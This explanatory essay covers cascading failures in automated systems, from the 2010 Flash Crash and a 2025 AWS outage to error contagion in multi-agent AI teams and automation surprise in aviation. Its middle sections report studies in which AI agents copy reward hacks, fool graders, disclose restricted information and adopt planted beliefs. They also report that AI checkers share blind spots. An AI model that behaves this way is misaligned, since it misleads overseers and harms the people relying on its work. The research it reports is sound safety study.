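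In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of "spoofing", which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The authorities said his orders had helped start the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

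Sarao manipulated the market on the day of the crash, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. They examined the full list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond. His sell orders were well away from the current price, and they found that imbalances that far from the price had almost no effect on what happened next. They concluded that the unsettled market and the fund's large sale were enough to explain the crash. They could not rule out that some trading programs tracked distant orders like Sarao's, because the firms keep their programs secret.

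Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall, as many retellings say it did. As the crash began, public reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could now tell old prices from new ones, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

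In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to the links between markets. Some traders buy in one market and sell in another whenever prices differ, which keeps the prices together. The two researchers write in INSEAD Knowledge that prices had already drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices drifted first were the first to crash. On their account, the crash happened partly because this link broke. Looser connections did not protect sellers, because each could then reach only the few buyers in its own market.

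Researchers disagree about what triggered the fall and how it ended, but they agree much more about the interaction of automated traders, which is part of all these explanations. The evidence is all about trading programs written by people, so it doesn't show how AI agents would behave in the same position.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and a large part of the internet runs on it. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of the same program interfered with each other.

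Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address. The machines behind that address change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carried out the plans. They ran independently in different places so that the work would continue if one failed.

The accident took several steps:

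- Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. One Enactor made this check and then ran into unusual delays.
- Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of them, applied it quickly everywhere, and started a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
- The slow Enactor now reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct, but was out of date.
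- The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use. This left the address record empty, and also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan.

Engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS fairly calls the cause a "latent defect". Each Enactor followed its instructions, but it made its check only once, at the start, which is unsafe if the job can take much longer than expected. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor to make the system more reliable, but running more than one also made a collision possible.

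The engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address at 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the disruption began. But the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because the recovery caused further problems.

AWS also rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease, a kind of temporary registration, on each physical server that hosts them, and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue.

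Suppose such a program can handle 1,000 renewals a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. It can get through a queue of 4,000 requests in time, but in a queue of 20,000 it reaches only the first 5,000 before they expire. Each later request has expired by its turn but still takes just as much work to process. It then rejoins a queue that is now 15,000 long, where it will expire again. From then on, the program still handles 1,000 requests a minute but completes no renewals.

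Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps a system down after the original trigger is gone. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* mentions outages at OpenAI and AWS as recent examples. On his blog, the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) quotes an earlier paper by Bronson and colleagues, who regard the loop, not the trigger, as the root cause. Many triggers can start the same loop, so fixing one leaves the system vulnerable to the others.

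AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new requests and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the leases were back. But the program that connects new virtual machines to the network had its own backlog, so new machines went into service before they had a connection. This caused automatic health checks to fail on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The checks kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. This slowed the checking system, which caused other automatic safeguards to take more equipment out of service. At 9:36 the engineers switched those safeguards off, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

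The outage also shows how specific an unplanned interaction can be. AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as intended. Its designers had built it to keep working if a system that holds account details stopped responding. During the outage, that system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Some parts of the system were more loosely coupled, and this slack stopped the disturbance from spreading further. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout because they did not need a new lease to continue. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

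### Flash war

Writers on autonomous weapons, including Scharre, have used the Flash Crash to describe a danger they call "flash war". They fear that opposing military systems could react to each other faster than commanders or governments can step in, and turn a minor clash into a major one that neither side wanted. For example, an air-defence system might fire on a drone that strays over a border, the other side's system might automatically strike the radar that guided the missile, and so on.

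The gain of the loop matters here as well. If each side answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just suffered, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original attack. With 0.8 times the force, it is about a tenth as strong. Speed does not change either result, but it determines how much time people have to intervene. If the two sides exchange one blow a day, their governments have ten days to telephone each other, but at one blow a second they have only ten seconds. A flash war would therefore need both strong feedback and tight coupling, and a government could try to prevent one by reducing either.

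The analogy between the Flash Crash and a "flash war" holds only in part. The Flash Crash is good evidence that competitors' automated systems can form a harmful loop that none of them planned, and the AWS outage shows that something similar can happen inside one well-run company. But neither is evidence of how likely such a loop is between armed forces. Opposing weapons seldom meet, while trading programs interact all day. Ships and aircraft also take time to move, and commanders can require a person's approval before anything fires. A flash war therefore seems most plausible in missile defence and cyberattacks, where a response may be needed within seconds.

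War is more dangerous in other ways. The Chicago exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every trade went through it, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Two countries at war have no common operator that can halt the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

Simulations can fill some of the gap. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulated market in which a large sale could produce a crash without any bad news. In their model, the risk depended on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on a company's real worth. A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a crash, but its builders choose how the simulated traders behave. If they simulated a war between automated forces, they would also have no real case to check it against.

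### AI agents in markets

Financial regulators have begun to ask whether AI agents could cause another crash. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that AI models might learn that periods of extreme volatility are profitable for the firms using them. The models might then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events", according to the committee's report, as quoted in *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

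That goes beyond the standard account of the Flash Crash. The fund's selling program could not learn and did not benefit from a falling price. An agent that profits from a feedback loop might keep it going, even if no one at the firm had asked it to. The committee was describing a possibility and had not observed this behavior.

A year later a committee of the British parliament accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in a letter published on 16 April 2026. As Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports, she wrote that the Bank was running simulations and working with counterparts abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests would focus on "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once and worsen a sell-off.

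Breeden returned to the subject on 30 June at a conference of central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. She warned of a "market meltdown" caused by agents that act rationally but all react to the same signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also doubted that regulators could rely on a person to oversee everything an agent does.

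The loop that drove down the E-mini needed traders with different habits, unlike herding, in which traders act alike. A fund sold in proportion to trading volume, and fast traders added to that volume by reselling. If every trader had used the fund's program, nobody would have been there to buy and resell the contracts. A test that checks only whether agents behave alike could miss such a loop.

There is also evidence that herding is dangerous. Something like it happened in the second stage of the Flash Crash, when many firms' systems stopped trading in response to the same fall in prices. In 2013, prices briefly crashed again after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. One message could cause the crash because so many traders were watching for the same kind of news.

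The Bank is also researching "kill switches" for AI trading agents, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch would have helped Knight Capital, where a single firm's system was at fault. But if a hundred firms set their switches to trip at the same fall in price, the switches would also make the firms act alike, as the automatic stops did in 2010.

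How much agents herd will depend largely on how similar they are. The trading firms of 2010 mostly wrote their own programs and kept them secret from each other, yet many stopped trading at about the same moment. Firms that rent their agents from the same few AI companies could end up with agents more alike than those programs were, perhaps without knowing it.

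## How one fault reaches many AI agents

When several AI agents make the same mistake, they may have passed it to one another, or each may have made it alone. In contagion, a fault passes from agent to agent. In a common-cause failure, agents fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency, such as a model, a set of instructions or a database, even if they have no contact with one another. For example, if a shop assistant misreads a price and tells a colleague, who tells another, the error spreads by contagion. If head office prints the wrong price in everyone's catalogue and all the assistants quote it, that is a common-cause failure.

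The two mechanisms need different remedies. Keeping the assistants apart would stop the rumour from spreading but would not fix the catalogue. An experimenter can often tell which mechanism is at work by running the agents separately and checking whether they still make the mistake. In working systems the two mix, because when one agent writes an error into a file that all the others read, its mistake becomes a common cause.

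### How far an error spreads

Suppose each error causes R further errors on average. The original error leads to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit, and only the number of agents within reach caps the spread. R is an average, so a particular error can still die out by luck when R is above 1.

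R works like the gain of the loop in the Flash Crash, and small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, from 10 to 5, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

R depends on how many agents read each agent's work and how likely each reader is to accept an error in it. If five agents read every message and each accepts a false claim one time in ten, R is 0.5. If the team's owner then lets ten agents read every message, R rises to 1, although each agent is as careful as before.

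### False claims in teams of agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced how errors spread through six widely used frameworks for running teams of AI agents. They altered the starting agent's instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many of the other agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in teams where one agent was assigned to review or test the work.

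They also fitted a more detailed version of the branching model. In each round, an agent that has accepted the error passes it to any given reader with probability β, and an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ. The error grows at first if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the links between agents run. In a team where each agent reads the work of k others, ρ is simply k. The fitted values of β ran from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ never exceeded 0.025. The agents accepted the error fairly easily and hardly ever dropped it afterwards.

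How far an error spread depended a good deal on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor passes messages between workers who do not talk to each other. An error planted with the supervisor infected the whole team, while one planted with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. Later corrections also left more work to undo. A correction at the second step came after one round of work based on the error, and one at the sixth came after nearly four rounds.

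These figures describe an error in an agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it never or almost never reached the final result in most settings, though in one it did so 46.7 per cent of the time. When they disguised the claim as legitimate business, it reached the final result 77 to 100 per cent of the time in five of the six frameworks. So teams of agents filter out some errors, but they are much worse at it when the error seems to come from a source they should trust.

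*EAIR*, the study of agents inside companies, supports the same conclusion. It covers 1,158 runs of five simulated office jobs on ten models. In one job, an agent had to review the evidence after someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an incident. Agents endorsed the false claim in 1.7 per cent of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20 per cent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the claim was false when it came from the vice-president.

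An error can become more definite as agents pass it along. In another of the jobs, agents handled a sales deal by summarising a meeting transcript, updating a customer database and writing an email to the customer. In one run, a finance manager voiced personal support for an 18 per cent discount that the pricing committee had not approved. The summary left out this limitation, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved.

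The final email misstated the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs. Of the 96 errors that appeared during handoffs, the agents caught 60 before the email reached the customer. They did far worse in a job where one agent fetched information from a specialist for someone who was entitled to only part of it. The specialists disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the agent in the middle passed it on 70 times. The specialists could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but none did in any of the 90 runs. When the researchers changed the system so that each request included the person's permissions, 20 new runs on one model produced no unauthorised disclosures.

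Some team failures involve no fault that spreads. In *EAIR*, five customer service agents could each compensate the same customer up to a personal limit. In 47 of 60 runs, their payments added up to more than the company's cap. Checking each payment against that agent's own limit would not have caught the problem, because each payment was within the rules.

The failures in a much larger collection look similar. Xie and colleagues summarise an analysis of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work, which sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the result. Vague instructions and weak delegation were recurring causes. In *EAIR*, an AI auditor went through 100 of these records and repeatedly found that a later agent had treated an early error or doubt as an established fact or a finished step.

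### Cheating that spreads

Agents can copy each other's conduct as well as each other's claims. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these instructions to make the faulty test pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

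When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

But a third of the agents in these teams had already cheated in the opening round, when the record was empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The outbreak began as a common-cause failure, because every agent had read the same sentence. It then spread much further by contagion.

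Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and its work was not labelled as accepted. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds, growing by about 40 per cent each round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

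Copying did not explain all of that growth. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had no cheat to imitate. The spread also depended heavily on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When the record showed one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

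About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models may still copy cheats, though, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 did so far more often than GPT-5.5.

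Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents producing proofs, described by the news site tbreak, the group had legitimately solved 37 problems when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the agents get the remaining 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, and some audited the fake proofs or warned others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

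Contagion and common cause can be hard to tell apart after the fact. During an OpenAI evaluation, agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board, which looks like contagion. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Ideas that have nothing to do with the task seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a coding project and told one of them to convert the others to a belief, such as a deep love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. They used an automated search to find the most persuasive instructions for that agent. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the love of whales and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful beliefs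 generally spread less well than harmless ones. For example, Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted the belief in AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not.

Beliefs also spread poorly when they had to pass through one intermediary to reach the rest of the team, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions almost always kept it from adopting them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Their results are more reassuring than Vaid's, perhaps because a cheat, unlike a belief about whales, helps an agent finish its job.

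The owner of a team of agents can put such a warning in every agent's instructions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation cannot instruct every agent when its own agents deal with agents belonging to others.

### The same mistake without contact

In his work on autonomous weapons, Scharre observed that people rarely all make the same mistake at once. A hundred soldiers in a confusing situation will react in different ways, but copies of one program may all react identically. A shared dependency can have a similar effect. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless cars stuck at dead traffic lights.

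Copies of a language model vary less than people would, even though the model chooses its words partly at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

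Similar choices can do harm when agents compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for such situations. That would probably have helped here, since the agents failed because they lacked contact with each other, but a forum can also spread faults from one agent to another. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than these did, because they will have different tasks and histories and run on different companies' models.

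Engineers were trying to avoid common-cause failures in software long before language models existed. One approach is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used a related method on the A310, where two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. These methods rely on different versions failing on different occasions.

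*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

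The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all the others succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the tests. Yet they failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and in some cases eight of them failed on the same test. If failures were independent, then even with every program failing on 1 per cent of the tests, eight would fail on the same test roughly once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. The students gave surprisingly similar answers in a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had been hardest, which suggested why their programs failed together.

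This qualifies Scharre's point but doesn't refute it. People who never meet can still make the same mistake if part of the problem is tricky. But only eight of the 27 failed, whereas all 27 would have failed if they had been identical copies of a faulty program.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce shared failures.

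*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

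Voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. Over the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

### Whether more checkers help

The same arithmetic applies when agents check each other's work. Suppose two checkers each miss 1 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1%, or 0.01 per cent. But if a tenth of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they share, those faults, 0.1 per cent of the total, get past both. Each checker also misses 0.9 per cent independently, so by chance both miss a further 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008 per cent. Together they miss about 0.11 per cent, nearly eleven times as much as fully independent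 checkers would.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed per million, if independent | Faults missed per million, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |

Adding a second checker is well worth it in both cases. A third with the same blind spot catches only 80 of the 1,081 remaining faults, and adding more checkers like it will never bring the number left below 1,000.

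Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

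Newer measurements are higher still. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), AI judges from two different model families gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both misjudged. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either, since language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently.

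These percentages can't be used directly in the two-checker example, because they describe cases in which both models were wrong and leave out how often one model catches what the other misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged other agents' work against checklists, their errors overlapped by 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding. Those figures are low enough to be encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the models, but they are still higher than the tenth in the example, and some of the overlap will be due to chance.

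Studies of voting also seem to disagree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing answers by agreement among different models worked better than using a single AI checker on all seven sets of problems. On Colombian law, however, a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but wrong answers often won the vote.

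The two results are compatible because they compare voting with different single models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the single checker judged its own answers, which models do badly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images without telling them who had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. A panel of different models can therefore be more accurate than a model checking its own answers and still be less accurate than the best model available.

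In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warned on theoretical grounds that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents they watch can fail along with them. Using a different model as the checker is sensible but may help only modestly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model shared 52.2 per cent of their findings, compared with 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models.

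Giving the checker its own evidence may help more. When the *EAIR* researchers required an independent check of the evidence before an incident report became official, none of 20 new runs falsely blamed the supplier. Xie and colleagues built a screening layer that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and checks doubtful ones against outside sources. In its strictest setting, the layer kept the planted error out of the final result in 94 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent when agents just reviewed their own messages. The screening used about four and a half times as much text processing for each successful run.

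Splitting the evidence among several agents can lead to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups tended to base their choice on the facts they all knew, as groups of people do.

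A checker also needs the power to remove what it finds. When Xie and colleagues kept their screening but removed its ability to block messages, only 3.1 per cent of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer read each agent's code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would have stopped those agents from cheating.

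## Opacity: what people cannot see

A checker can catch only what it can see, and people often see very little of what an automated system is doing. This opacity comes in three kinds. Suppose a hotel's AI agent orders 4,000 eggs:

- The model is opaque when nobody can say why it chose an action. The agent may have planned for a big wedding, or it may have misread a recipe.
- The state is opaque when instruments or logs do not show what is happening. The hotel's screen shows "order sent" whether or not the supplier has accepted the order.
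- The whole is opaque when each party sees only its own part. The wedding planner's agent has already ordered eggs for the same party from another farm, and neither farm knows about the other.

Removing one kind of opacity leaves the others. Engineers might find that the hotel's agent had sensibly allowed four eggs for each of 1,000 guests, but 8,000 eggs would still arrive. A better screen would show that the supplier had accepted the order, but not the order at the other farm.

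The same distinction applies to real accidents. Engineers understood the physics of the reactor at Three Mile Island, but the crew could not see that a valve was open. In the Flash Crash, anyone at the fund could have explained its selling rule, but they could not see what other traders were doing with the contracts. With a chess program, by contrast, both players can see the whole board and every move, but even the program's makers may be unable to say why it moved a bishop.

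### Why a model's choices are hard to explain

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave an early and widely used definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are.

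A better instrument would have shown the stuck valve at the time, so it was opaque only in the ordinary sense. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque, because they involve so many calculations, done so fast, that no person or group could follow them. More instruments would not help much. He quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

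Although Humphreys was writing about simulations, a language model presents much the same problem. Its owner can record every number it computes but has no way to get from those billions of numbers to a reason that a person would recognise.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* describes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first two are secrecy, when a program's owner hides how it works, and lack of skill, when the people it affects cannot read code. Publishing the program would address the secrecy, and teaching people to read code would address the lack of skill. The third source could remain even then, because a program that learns from data may work in a way that does not match how people reason. A spam filter, for example, may classify an email by adding up small weights for thousands of words, which leaves no short explanation for the result.

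Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. He argues that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces the results it does. This definition is better suited to studying accidents, because nobody needs to know every step of a process to run it safely. A driver needs to know that brakes fade on a long descent, but not the chemistry of brake fluid. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent mostly needs to know under what conditions it might delete something.

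### Automation surprise

Airline pilots ran into these problems when computers took over much of the flying. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe automation surprise, in which the automatic system's action, or failure to act, surprises the crew. The pilots they studied asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

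A mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot does. On early Airbus A320s, the same knob set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Dialling in 33 could mean a slope of 3.3 degrees or a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as steep at landing speed. Autopilots can also change modes by themselves, in response to the pilot's other inputs or to conditions outside. If the crew don't notice the change, they will expect the aircraft to do something different from what the autopilot is now set to do.

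Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The users have gaps in their idea of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

An AI agent working alone on a long job can easily meet all three.

Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from their displays. For example, they saw it fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Finding out this late uses up time they may need for the recovery. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute and the crew notices twenty seconds late, the aircraft is already 500 feet too low.

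Training only partly closes this gap in understanding. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by aircraft automation. Depending on the case, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation. More experienced pilots did no better. The range suggests that some parts of the automation are much harder to understand than others, so an average score for understanding the autopilot would hide which parts are dangerous.

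Automation surprises seldom end in accidents. Woods and Sarter saw many of them in full flight simulations, but in service they occurred occasionally and mostly did no harm. Skilled crews usually caught the problem. In the rare accidents, a small mismatch combined with other problems, such as fatigue or an unusual flight, and the crew and the automation together turned a recoverable situation into a disaster. Woods and Sarter call these "going sour" accidents. The equipment often works as designed, so designers tended to blame the crew.

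Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor falsely showed a steep angle, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots on the first flight did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training.

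An engineer could explain the logic of MCAS in a few minutes, so it was not opaque in the way a language model is. But the crews had trouble seeing the state of the aircraft. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, notes that each pilot has separate instruments. When one side fails, neither pilot can tell which from their own instruments alone, so they have to talk to each other to work it out. The crews had to do this while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

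### Eighteen aviation cases

A re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues in 2025 looked at what the automation did, step by step, in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the slides of a talk he gave that December, lists its findings. Several of them concern automation that hides trouble:

- One automatic system can conceal that another is misbehaving or has the wrong settings.
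- A system that compensates for another's fault can bring the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.
- Systems meant to deal with failures can fail too. If they miss a fault, the crew takes longer to diagnose it, and a false alert can prompt the crew to do the wrong thing.
- Hidden links can make backups fail together, so that equipment designed as a safeguard turns into a single point of failure.
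- Crews may not be able to tell which system currently controls what, and the automation may change its own configuration without making this clear.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it, which is probably the least obvious form of opacity. Suppose ice slowly builds up on one wing, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by steering a little harder against it each minute. The flight feels normal and the instruments look fine, so the pilot doesn't notice that the autopilot is using up the margin needed to recover. When the autopilot reaches its limit and switches off, the aircraft suddenly rolls to one side, and the pilot has no idea how long the problem has been building.

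The re-analysis also found that crews were central to resolving the automation's misbehaviour, usually by changing which systems were on and what those systems controlled. Removing the crew would therefore prevent some failures, but it would also remove the people who fixed many of the others.

The eighteen cases are good evidence that these mechanisms are real, because investigators had already examined them. But they cannot show how often the mechanisms occur, because all eighteen went wrong. A collection of incidents leaves out flights on which an autopilot handled a problem and the plane landed safely.

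In the talk, Woods applies the same lessons to AI agents. He expects agents to misbehave more seriously as companies give them more authority, and he thinks current practice is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". His main worry is the literal-minded machine, a concern he traces to Norbert Wiener in 1950. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation it assumes but cannot detect when the actual situation is different. MCAS did this when it responded to a false angle reading from its sensor.

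One of Woods's proposals is a display he calls a What's Next diagram, which would show what each software agent is about to do alongside other events. A log shows people what has already happened, but most automation surprises come from what the system does next. Custom-made examples exist, but Woods says no tools yet exist for building such displays on a large scale. An AI agent may also be harder to predict than an autopilot, which follows fixed rules once it is in a given mode.

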